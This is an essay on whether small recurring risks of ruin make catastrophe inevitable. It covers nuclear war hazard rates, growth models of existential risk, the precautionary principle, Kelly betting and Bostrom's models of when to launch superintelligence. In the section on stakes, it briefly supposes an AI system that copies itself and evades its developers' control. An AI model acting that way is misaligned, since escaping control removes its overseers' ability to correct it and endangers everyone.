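Nye objects to coin tosses as a model of nuclear war because they are independent, whereas human decisions affect one another. He argues that the risk was lower in 1963 because it had been so high in 1962. This is a good reason to doubt that the hazard rate is constant, but dependence alone does not mean that disaster can be avoided indefinitely. A hazard rate is the chance of disaster given everything that has happened so far, so the survival product holds whether or not the years are independent. If frightened leaders take care after each crisis and then relax, the risk may rise and fall forever around the same average, and war is still certain eventually.

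There is a similar gap in *Reflections*, Scouras's conclusion to a study of how deterrence might fail. Scouras points out that the argument for inevitable catastrophe assumes the yearly risk never declines, and considers this improbable over long periods because the world changes so fast. But catastrophe is still inevitable if the risk declines for a while and then levels off above zero. Rapid change could also increase the risk.

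Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, sides with Hellman. He argues that human control over the risk makes no difference to the statistics. In a city with ten murders a year, each murder depends on somebody's choice, yet we can be confident there will be another within a decade. But he makes an exception for "a drastic change", and his actual disagreement with Nye is about that exception. He cites Avenhaus and colleagues in support of near-inevitability, but their result supports him only if the yearly reductions stop or dwindle.

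Rendall offers an explanation of why successive generations might keep accepting the risk of nuclear war. A country with nuclear weapons enjoys their benefits now, while much of the expected harm falls on people who are not yet born. Each generation may therefore gain more from deterrence than it expects to lose, up to the generation in which war breaks out. Opinion surveys are consistent with this. In 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lives at close to 50%, yet in mid-2022, during the war in Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem. These results show that people can believe in a large risk without demanding that governments reduce it, though they don't prove that the risk will stay the same.

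### When the hazard rate is uncertain

Nobody knows the hazard rate for nuclear war, and experts disagree widely about it. Scouras describes a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office that asked for the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion within ten years. The 79 answers ranged from 0 to 100%, and only 18 fell in the most common range, 1 to 9%.

Such uncertainty changes the cumulative risk. Suppose a person thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 0% or 2%. The average is 1%, and for the coming year the person faces the same risk as someone who knows that it is 1%. Over a century, the chance of survival is

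0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 57%

compared with 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, for the known 1%. The difference arises because a high risk does most of its damage early. In the 2% case disaster has probably happened before the century is over, and the remaining years of high risk add little, whereas in the 0% case the world is safe throughout.

The same effect appears in Hellman's estimates. He calculates that a risk of a third of a percent a year adds up to 25% over an 85-year life, and a risk of 3% a year adds up to 92%. If the annual rate is equally likely to be a third of a percent, 1% or 3%, the lifetime risk is 58%. Using the average of the three rates, 1.44%, gives 71%.

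This correction applies only when people are uncertain about a rate that stays the same. If each year's risk were drawn afresh from between 0% and 2%, the chance of surviving a century would be 37% again. Hellman relies on this second kind of uncertainty when he uses a constant rate for the future. He thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. Since nobody can predict when the next such month will come, he spreads the risk evenly over time.

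Nor does uncertainty remove the long-run problem unless some of the possibilities are completely safe. The person who gives even odds to 0% and 2% always has at least a 50% chance of survival, however long the period. If the safer possibility is 0.01% a year instead of zero, the chance of surviving a century is still 56%, but disaster is certain eventually. (Each year without disaster also makes the safer possibility more likely, although the danger itself has not changed.)

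### Growing out of danger

Economists have proposed a reason why the hazard rate might fall even if people's values don't change. Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), in *Existential risk and growth*, model a society in which technology raises consumption and can also cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. The society can give up some consumption to make itself safer. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and they have a better future to lose, so they become willing to spend more on safety. Under broad conditions, the best policy makes the hazard rate rise and then fall, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve.

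An earlier draft by Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may now be near the top of the curve, in a "time of perils". According to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk and growth* (2019), people in such a time have technologies that could destroy them but are not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety.

In the model, faster growth can reduce the cumulative risk. Suppose the dangerous stage lasts 50 years at a hazard rate of 1% a year, which gives a cumulative risk of 39%. If growth is twice as fast and the stage lasts only 25 years, the risk falls to 22%. If faster growth also raises the hazard rate to 1.5%, the risk is 31%, which is still below 39%. If it more than doubles the hazard rate, the cumulative risk rises. The newest version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), concludes that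 once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

This benefit from speed depends on treating the danger as a state risk. If the danger is a step risk that comes from inventing a technology, hurrying does not reduce it and may leave people less time to take care. Aschenbrenner and Trammell acknowledge that acceleration can fail to reduce risk if it adds enough to cumulative risk directly, or if policy goes badly enough wrong. In the earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner says that catastrophe may be impossible to avert if risk grows strongly with the size of the economy and research brings rapidly diminishing returns.

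Some evidence suggests that richer societies do put more weight on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) mentions the growing share of spending that goes to health and the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. Health spending is weak evidence, however, because health care mostly protects the people who pay for it. A country that gives up a dangerous weapon or technology bears the loss itself, shares the benefit with everyone else, and may fall behind its rivals. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* makes this objection to Aschenbrenner's draft, arguing that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are.

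*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds a possibility specific to AI. If advanced AI systems run the economy, and developers fixed the systems' values before anyone realised that higher consumption increases the risk, the turn towards safety may never happen. In the paper's calculations, the hazard rate rises with consumption, either slowly and without limit or towards a ceiling. In both cases, as long as the economy keeps growing, the total hazard grows without limit and extinction is certain.

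The value of reducing extinction risk now depends greatly on whether the danger is temporary. Harris (2023), in *Summary*, introduces a paper in which the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the view that slightly reducing the risk of extinction has astronomical value. If every century carries a 20% risk of extinction, humanity can expect four more full centuries, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk is 20% this century but 0.1% in each later one, removing this century's risk raises the expected number from 800 to 1,000.

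People who believe in a time of perils can therefore justify far greater sacrifices now than people who expect the danger to last. Thorstad doubts that the evidence for such a steep and lasting fall in risk is good enough. The risk per century would have to fall from 20% to 0.1%, a factor of 200, and no later technology could push it back up. Even a constant risk of 0.1% per century eventually leads to extinction, although the cumulative risk takes about 69,000 years to reach 50%.

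## Does the possibility of ruin justify refusing every bet?

If even a tiny constant risk eventually leads to extinction, perhaps nobody should accept any risk of that kind. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) come close to this view in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They think policy makers should refuse any action suspected of threatening society or nature as a whole unless scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead.

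Taleb and colleagues argue that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable", because ruin is permanent and small risks of it accumulate. Someone who accepts a one in 10,000 risk because it is small has the same reason to accept the next one.

In the last step, they measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so they count permanent and total destruction as infinite harm. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. This makes cost-benefit analysis, which compares expected gains with expected losses, useless. Doubt about the science strengthens the case for caution, because it widens the range of possible outcomes and makes ruin more likely. A giant revolver isn't safe just because it did not fire last time, so a clean record does little to show that a risk is safe to take.

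Taleb and colleagues argue for refusing a bet outright only when its harm can spread through a whole system. They exempt crossing the road, because one pedestrian's death does not cause other people to die. They also exempt vaccines and limited use of antibiotics. They exempt small amounts of nuclear energy because an accident would damage a region rather than the world, and researchers understand the risks well enough to weigh them against the benefits. They do not exempt genetically modified crops. They argue that these crops can breed with wild plants and spread beyond control, so even a small planting puts the whole system at risk.

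The statistician Andrew Gelman is wary of arguments about the burden of proof, but he agrees that risks that hit everyone at once need separate treatment. Suppose each of 1,000 towns has a 1% chance of destruction. On average, ten towns will be lost, whether the towns face independent dangers or a single event that would destroy them all. But the chance of losing all 1,000 is 1% if they share one danger, and one in 10²⁰⁰⁰ if their dangers are independent.

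### What an infinite cost does to a decision

If losing every town is an infinite loss, then a thousand unconnected local risks also have an infinite expected loss, because the chance of losing every town is still more than zero, even at one in 10²⁰⁰⁰. Local harm is then no longer exempt. Taleb and colleagues avoid this by treating the probability of some risks as practically zero, such as the natural variations that the earth has survived for three billion years. That is sensible, but somebody then has to estimate probabilities and decide which ones are small enough to ignore, and treating ruin as an infinite loss was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

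Assigning ruin an infinite cost also makes it impossible to compare two options that both risk it. Suppose a government must store a virus in one of two laboratories, and the chance of an escape that ends humanity is 1% in one and 50% in the other. Both options have an infinite expected cost, so the calculation ranks them equally. The government could instead minimise the chance of ruin first and consider other benefits only to break ties. It would then choose the safer laboratory, but it would also have to give up a cure for cancer if doing so reduced the chance of ruin by one in a trillion. Almost every policy changes the chance of ruin by a tiny amount, so ordinary benefits would almost never affect the decision.

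The loss from ruin may be finite. A reader of Gelman's blog points out that if all the lives people could ever lead have a finite total value, ruin destroys only a finite amount. The claim that small risks accumulate supports this objection. If other causes carry a constant extinction risk of 0.1% per century, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 more centuries, so ruin today would take away only that much. Taleb and colleagues could answer that a society which followed their principle would remove most of the other risks. Even so, such a society would still face asteroids and eventually the death of the sun.

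If the loss from ruin is finite, however large, it can be weighed against the benefits of a bet. Suppose ruin is a million times as bad as the benefit of some action is good. The action is then worth taking if the chance of ruin is below about one in a million, so refusing is clearly right at one in 10,000 and wrong at one in a billion. A large finite loss can therefore justify demanding very strong evidence of safety, but not refusing every bet regardless of the odds.

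### The size of the stake

A gambler's chance of ruin depends on how much she stakes as well as on the odds. Suppose she has a 55% chance of winning each bet at even money, stakes one unit every time and means to play forever. Let *r* be the chance that she will at some point be one unit poorer than she is now. Either she loses the next bet, or she wins it and later falls by two units, which has probability *r*²:

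*r* = 0.45 + 0.55*r*²

The solutions are 1 and 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and the smaller one applies because the game favours her. To lose a fortune of 10 units, she has to fall by one unit ten times, which has a chance of (0.45/0.55)¹⁰, or about 13%. If she starts with 30 units, the chance is about 0.2%.

She can therefore go on taking risks forever and probably never go broke. As her fortune grows, she needs a longer losing streak to lose it, so her hazard rate falls in the way that makes lasting survival possible. If she instead staked her whole fortune on every bet, she would have only a 5% chance of surviving five bets. She also needs the advantage, because in a fair game *r* equals 1 and she eventually loses everything no matter how much she starts with.

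In 1956 John Kelly worked out how much of a fortune to stake on a favourable bet. Suppose a gambler can double her stake with a probability of 75% and otherwise loses it. If she stakes a fraction *f* of her money, a win multiplies her fortune by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Her long-run growth depends on the average of the logarithms:

0.75 log(1 + *f*) + 0.25 log(1 − *f*)

This is largest when *f* is one half. For any even-money bet where the probability *p* of winning is above one half, the best fraction to stake is 2*p* − 1, so the gambler with a 55% chance should stake a tenth of their money. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with $100 and makes five of the 75% bets.

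| Share staked each time | Average result | Middle result | Long-run growth per bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $128 | $132 | 5% |
| 50% (Kelly) | $305 | $253 | 14% |
| 90% | $641 | $130 | −9% |
| 100% | $759 | $0 | loses everything |

Staking everything gives the highest average only because she has a 24% chance of ending with $3,200. The other 76% of the time, she ends with nothing. Anyone who regularly stakes more than about 84% of their money will see it shrink in the long run, even though every bet is in their favour.

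Kelly's rule does not rely on a theory of how much people value money, and he considered utility "too general to shed any light on the specific problems", as quoted in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011). Yet the rule gives the same advice as maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the rule again treats ruin as infinitely bad, and a strict follower refuses any bet that could take everything, however unlikely the loss or large the prize. This rarely troubles a gambler, who can stake less, but it matters a great deal when the only choice is to stake everything or nothing.

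### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters also starts from the gap between average and middle results in his broader attack on economics. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018) describes a fair coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. Across many gamblers, average wealth rises by 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a single gambler who keeps playing loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, an initial $100 has grown to about $13,000 on average, but the middle result is 52 cents and only about 14% of gamblers are ahead.

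Peters and Adamou call a quantity ergodic if its average over all possible outcomes equals its average over time for one person. Wealth in the coin game is not ergodic, and they argue that a person who lives only one life should care about growth over time. For bets that multiply wealth, this means following the Kelly rule, which does not always require refusing the bet. A gambler who exposes only a quarter of her wealth to the same coin can expect her total wealth to grow over time by about 0.6% a round.

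Economists have replied sharply. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, say that Peters misunderstands expected utility, which does not require anyone to experience the average outcome or believe in parallel worlds. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth would also turn down the coin game. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, complains that the approach makes few testable predictions and adds nothing to Kelly.

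Toda's complaint about testing now looks too strong. In a September 2026 revision of their paper, Peters and Adamou match many other utility functions to particular ways wealth can change. They predict that people's attitudes to risk will shift when their wealth starts to change in a different way, and cite experiments in which this happened. (Doctor and colleagues had attributed an early result of this kind to bets that multiply wealth being harder to judge.) But a prediction about how people behave cannot show whether they ought to refuse a risk of ruin.

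Doctor and colleagues raise another objection that bears more directly on ruin. They imagine someone with $10,000 who must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, so she is certain to end with less than a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 each round with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise divides it by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Process B gives her a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million, yet process A has the higher average growth rate because the rare loss under B is so extreme.

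Defenders of growth rates can answer that three rounds are far too few. *Menger 1934 revisited* concedes that time averages are useful only if a system has time to pass through the relevant range of outcomes. That is a fair answer to the example, but it also limits how far the theory applies to rare disasters. A society that will face a danger only once or a few times can't decide whether to accept it by averaging over an endless series of rounds.

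### Repeating a bet

The economist Paul Samuelson offered his lunch companions a bet on a coin toss, to win $200 or lose $100. One of them refused because the loss would hurt more than the gain would please him, but said he would accept 100 such bets, which would have given him a better than 99% chance of coming out ahead. Samuelson's *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963) argued that it was a mistake to refuse one bet but accept 100.

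Samuelson proved that if someone would refuse a single bet at every level of wealth they might reach, they should also refuse any series of such bets. The proof works backwards. After 99 tosses, his colleague would still refuse the hundredth, so he should prefer a series of 99 to a series of 100. By the same reasoning, he should prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

Few people are likely to refuse the single toss at every level of wealth, as the condition requires. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth refuses it only if she has less than $200. Someone who refused the toss and was equally cautious at every level of wealth would also have to refuse a coin toss between losing $145 and winning a billion dollars. Samuelson warned that his theorem does not mean that anyone who refuses a single bet must refuse every series. In *Adding Risks* (1999), Ross confirmed that accepting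 a long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility.

A longer series can also be harder to accept. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, found that people who become less cautious as they grow richer need more wealth to accept a longer series. The person with logarithmic utility needs more than $200 for one toss but more than $10,000 for a hundred, because she must be able to cover a hundred losses. If she has exactly $10,000, she refuses a series with an average gain of $5,000 because she has about a one in 10³⁰ chance of losing everything.

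But Samuelson assumed that the gambler has to finish the series. If she can leave whenever she likes, she can begin with her $10,000 and stop if she ever falls close to $200. She then faces no risk of ruin, so a series she ought to refuse as a fixed contract becomes worth starting. People who live with an ongoing risk may have this freedom, if they notice their losses in time and are able to leave.

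Samuelson also suggested that his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Together they gain $50 on average, the most he could lose is $100, and his chance of coming out ahead is still better than 99%. Samuelson called this subdividing a risk, as opposed to adding risks. Testing a technology in a hundred separate places, each with a small share of what could be lost, subdivides the risk, while exposing the whole world to it a hundred times adds risks.

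### Double or nothing with the Earth

Conversely, the theorem implies that someone who would accept a single bet at every level of wealth should accept any finite series of them, even if it will almost certainly end in ruin. The economist Tyler Cowen put a case like this to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). Cowen's game offers a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and the player can keep going, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried believed strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He accepted the game with some caveats, such as whether the second Earth would really add as much value as the first. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that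 it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is about 0.12%. Planning to stop one round later always has a higher expected value, but planning never to stop leaves nothing, with probability 1. So even someone who is completely neutral about risk has to choose a stopping point, although no stopping point is the best one.

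A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers, as Confino reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (2024). The fraud does not show where his reasoning about the Earth went wrong. In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Sarah Constantin asks which of his assumptions to reject. She considers rejecting the idea that the value of money rises in proportion to its amount, but she wants to keep calculated risks and the use of probabilities.

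Rejecting the assumption that value is proportional to the number of Earths solves only part of the problem. If the value of several Earths is the square root of their number, one round at 51% is worth 0.51 × √2, or 0.72, compared with 1 for declining, so the player should decline. At 75%, however, the round is worth 1.06, and she should keep playing because the comparison is the same however many Earths there are. She will eventually stop if value has a ceiling. For example, if no number of Earths can be worth more than ten times the present one, another round at 51% is worth at most 5.1 times the present Earth, so she will stop by the time she has reached that value.

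The Kelly rule recommends staking 2% at 51% odds, but Cowen's player cannot stake only 2% of the Earth. The blogger Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to technology in a 2023 post, "Kelly Bets on Civilization". He thinks people should accept most new technologies, because they are good bets and people lose only part of what they have if one fails. He makes an exception for technologies that could destroy civilisation, possibly including AI, because nobody should repeatedly stake everything, even on good bets.

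We can tell which technologies stake everything by asking whether a smaller trial reduces the largest possible loss. One nuclear reactor puts less at risk than a thousand do, but a plant that spreads uncontrollably could do the same damage whether it starts in one field or in a thousand. Taleb and colleagues use essentially this test to separate nuclear energy from modified crops, and it is the most useful part of their argument. Modified crops may not belong with the uncontrollable plant, though. As another reader of Gelman's blog objects, several of the harms Taleb and colleagues describe, such as toxins in food, could be serious without ruining everything. An AI system that could copy itself and evade control would stake everything even if its developers first released it to a handful of users.

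Reducing the chance of a total loss is different from reducing the stake. Someone who loses 1% of a fortune can learn from the loss and play again, but someone who takes a 1% chance of losing all of it may never get another turn. When people can reduce the stake, the possibility of ruin is a reason to do that and then accept good bets. When they can't, they have to judge whether the benefit justifies the remaining chance of ruin, which depends on what happens if they refuse. Taleb and colleagues reject the argument that the world needs modified crops to prevent famine, and compare it to urging poor people to play Russian roulette as a way out of poverty. The comparison works only if people who decline to play are safe, which is not true of people facing famine.

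## What if declining the gamble is also dangerous?

Famine is one of many dangers that continue when people decline a gamble. Bostrom's 2026 paper centers on the most general one, ordinary death. The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

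The patient in his surgery analogy has severe heart disease. Without a bypass operation, they can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. They may die during the operation, but if it succeeds they gain many years of better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the odds, how much the patient values later years, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available.

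### The break-even risk

Bostrom's simplest model offers two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. With it, he assumes, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching increases average life expectancy when

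(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life in each case. Launching is better when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

A person with a constant death rate *m* can expect to live 1/*m* years, so the fraction compares the life people have with the life they could gain. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the present 40, the break-even risk is one in three. If life also becomes twice as good, the break-even risk rises to two in three.

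Russian roulette would pass the same test if survivors could expect to live for 1,400 years. The 97% figure therefore depends as much on how long survivors would live as on the danger of refusing to play.

### How long to wait

A patient can also postpone the operation. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a minimal model of this choice, which sets the state risk of waiting against the step risk of launching. Suppose humanity faces a constant extinction hazard *m* until somebody launches superintelligence, and is safe afterwards if the launch succeeds. The launch risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a rate *r* as safety research advances. The chance of surviving both the wait and a launch at time *t* is

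e⁻ᵐᵗ(1 − *p*₀e⁻ʳᵗ)

Let *p* be the launch risk at a given moment. Waiting costs *m*(1 − *p*) a year, because a disaster in the meantime would take away a 1 − *p* chance of success. In return, the launch risk falls by *rp* a year. While *p* is high the gain is larger than the cost, and the best time to launch is when the two are equal:

*m*(1 − *p*) = *rp*, so *p* = *m*/(*m* + *r*)

Suppose the launch risk is 10% today and shrinks at 10% a year. If humanity's background hazard is 0.1% a year, the best plan is to wait until the launch risk is about 1%, which takes 23 years. The wait raises humanity's chance of survival from 90% to about 97%.

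If *m* is 2.5% a year, the death rate of someone with 40 years left, the formula gives 20%. That is above today's 10%, so the best plan for that person is to launch at once. Waiting 23 years would cut their chance of living through a successful launch from 90% to 56%. Both calculations assume the same technology and safety research, but they give different answers because the earlier one is about the survival of humanity and this one is about the survival of people who are already alive.

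A government that expects a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war falls in between. It would serve its own interests best by launching when the risk reached 9%, long before the best moment for humanity.

Refusing forever can also be right in this model, but only if the launch risk always exceeds the risk that remains without a launch. Under a constant background hazard, extinction is certain eventually, so even a very risky launch is better than never launching. If the background hazard falls fast enough that the total remaining risk is 5%, nobody should launch at a risk above 5%. The model also assigns no value to the centuries humanity might have before extinction. Anyone who values those centuries has a further reason to hesitate.

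Bostrom's own timing model counts expected years of life instead of the chance of survival. It leads to almost the same rule, which is to launch when the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

or, written as a waiting time,

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Someone who thinks the risk is already lower than that should launch immediately, and someone who puts it at 50% should wait 9.4 years. The waits are longest when progress is fairly slow, because fast progress soon makes launching safe enough, and extremely slow progress makes waiting almost useless unless the risk is very high.

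The 19% is an average over people with different interests. By the same formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch risk of up to 48%, while someone with sixty years left should accept only up to 13%. Bostrom concludes more generally that people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. He adds that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members would also launch sooner.

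### Discounting and risk aversion

Many people care less about a year of life the further away it is. If they discount the future at 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in today's terms and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The break-even risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 44%.

The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for several combinations of risk and safety progress. Each column adds one assumption to those of the previous column.

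| Launch risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | 3% discounting | Life twice as good after launch | Mild risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | 1% | launch now | 29.1 years | launch now | 4.4 years |
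| 80% | 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting matters most when safety improves slowly. At a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Doubling the quality of later life makes an immediate launch best again.

However, a better prize can't always justify launching immediately. Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year and people discount future benefits at 3% a year. Even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, they should wait whenever the risk is above 34%, because waiting makes a successful launch more likely.

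Bostrom points out that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He models this risk aversion by raising the amount of life, after discounting and adjustment for quality, to the power of 0.74, a typical value from health economics. Someone with these preferences refuses the coin flip, since it is worth 0.5 × 2⁰·⁷⁴, or about 0.84, compared with 1 for declining. This is still mild caution, and it lengthens most of the waits in the table by only a year or two. A more cautious person might think that no life, however long, could be worth more than one and a quarter times the life they already expect. If the choice is between now and never, that person should accept a risk of at most 20%.

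### Why a pause might come late

In the model so far, the launch risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished system, because they can then examine and test it. In a more detailed model, he assumes a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fast progress, and much slower progress after that.

Suppose a finished system has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk at a rate of 90% a year for the first six months. At that rate, it is worth waiting until the risk is about 1%. But after six months the risk has fallen only to 9.5%, and progress slows to 10% a year. At the slower rate, any risk below 19% is low enough to launch, so the developers should launch then.

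This is the reasoning behind Bostrom's slogan "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once a capable system exists. In some, it is also best to hurry through the years before that, when safety research achieves less.

The advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has yet observed, and on having time to use it. Bostrom himself estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead. If the burst never comes, developers who hurried will have given up years of steady progress for nothing. Waiting may also become more dangerous just as advanced systems appear, for instance if weaker AI helps people make biological weapons.

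### When the prize is wealth

People who refuse the gamble may give up wealth rather than years of life. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the working paper for Jones's 2024 article on growth and extinction, describes an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society can run it for any length of time before switching it off permanently. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times consumption per person. The first year of AI therefore has an expected cost of 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and a gain of 10%, so it is worth having.

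As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable relative to what they consume. They should switch the AI off when

δ × *v* = *g*

where δ is the extinction hazard, *v* is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. With Jones's figures, that happens when *v* reaches ten. If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, the expected cost is 12% of consumption from the outset, and society should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both hazard figures "completely made up".

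How long the AI should run at a hazard of 1% depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people grow richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit, but when γ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling. The first three columns of figures are Jones's. The last column follows from his assumptions and gives the largest one-time extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption.

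| γ | Years of running the AI | Growth in consumption | Extinction risk accepted | Limit for infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | no limit below 100% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 8% |

When γ is 2, people today already have six-sevenths of the highest utility they could reach. Unlimited wealth can add only the remaining seventh, so it isn't worth a risk greater than one in seven.

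Jones finds that the acceptable risk is higher if AI also reduces mortality. Extra years of life are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away, and they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. In a now-or-never choice, people who value each year equally would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's life expectancy at today's living standards. This is the main reason Bostrom's break-even risk is so much higher than the risks Jones would accept when γ is 2 or more.

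Jones's simple model also leaves out background danger, so a society that switches the AI off is safe and just stops getting richer. Future generations make no difference to his answer, because extinction and faster growth would both affect all of them. They matter far more when the main benefit is a longer life for people already alive.

### People who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected there that this is like advising someone willing to kill others to avoid their own death. He added that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on a very slim hope of immortality. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom finds the restriction especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to people in the far future. He also suspects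 that readers will take the results as advice, while Bostrom can always reply that he was only exploring one point of view.

In his forum replies, Bostrom says he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure about ethics gives several moral views a say. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their existing citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. Habryka answers that practically any politician would see universal infertility as a catastrophe, even if everyone now alive lived happily. Another commenter cites a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not find extinction uniquely bad.

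The disagreement matters even to people who care mainly about the living. One reader of Bostrom's forum post recalculated the waiting times for people who would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, their wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. The longer wait cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%, and these people still expect to live about 1,000 years. Bostrom also acknowledges in his notes that very long delays can be best for humanity if they reduce the risk of extinction.

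The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit points out that existing people also want their children to have happy lives and do not want the world to end. Bostrom replies that adults care about their ageing parents too, which favours an earlier launch, but he accepts that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis. This is a considerable gap, since extinction would frustrate that wish.

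### How much the benefits matter

Another reader complained that 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million years would have made an immediate launch look best in almost every case. Bostrom says he picked the number "somewhat arbitrarily", to show that people's life expectancy could rise even at quite high levels of AI risk. He adds that the later models do not always favour launching immediately, even if people could live for a billion years. The arithmetic supports this, since at a 3% discount rate a billion years is worth 33.3 years in today's terms, compared with 32.6 for 1,400 years.

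Whether AI would lengthen lives substantially matters much more. If it added only 20 years, the break-even risk with 3% discounting would be 15%, slightly less than the one-in-six risk in Russian roulette. Someone who expects so small a gain has no more reason to go ahead under the surgery analogy than under the roulette analogy.

The benefits may also go to only a few people. Suppose one person in ten gets 1,400 years after a successful launch and everyone else keeps their present 40. Average life expectancy is then 176 years and the break-even risk is 77%, but nine people in ten gain nothing and should refuse any risk. Several forum critics fear outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously should accept a lower risk than any of these models suggest, because death is the worst outcome in them.

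### Break-even and acceptability

At the break-even point, launching is no better than refusing, even by the standard used to calculate that point. A patient with 40 years left gains nothing on average from an operation that kills 97% of patients and gives the survivors 1,400 years.

A failed launch would also kill everyone at once, whereas a failed heart operation kills only one patient. A critic commenting on Bostrom's forum post uses this difference to argue against him, imagining a deal that is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the rest 1,400 years of life. Most people would find the deal horrifying, yet it produces the same average life expectancy as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone. The launch is arguably worse, because it will probably leave no one to have children or carry anything on.

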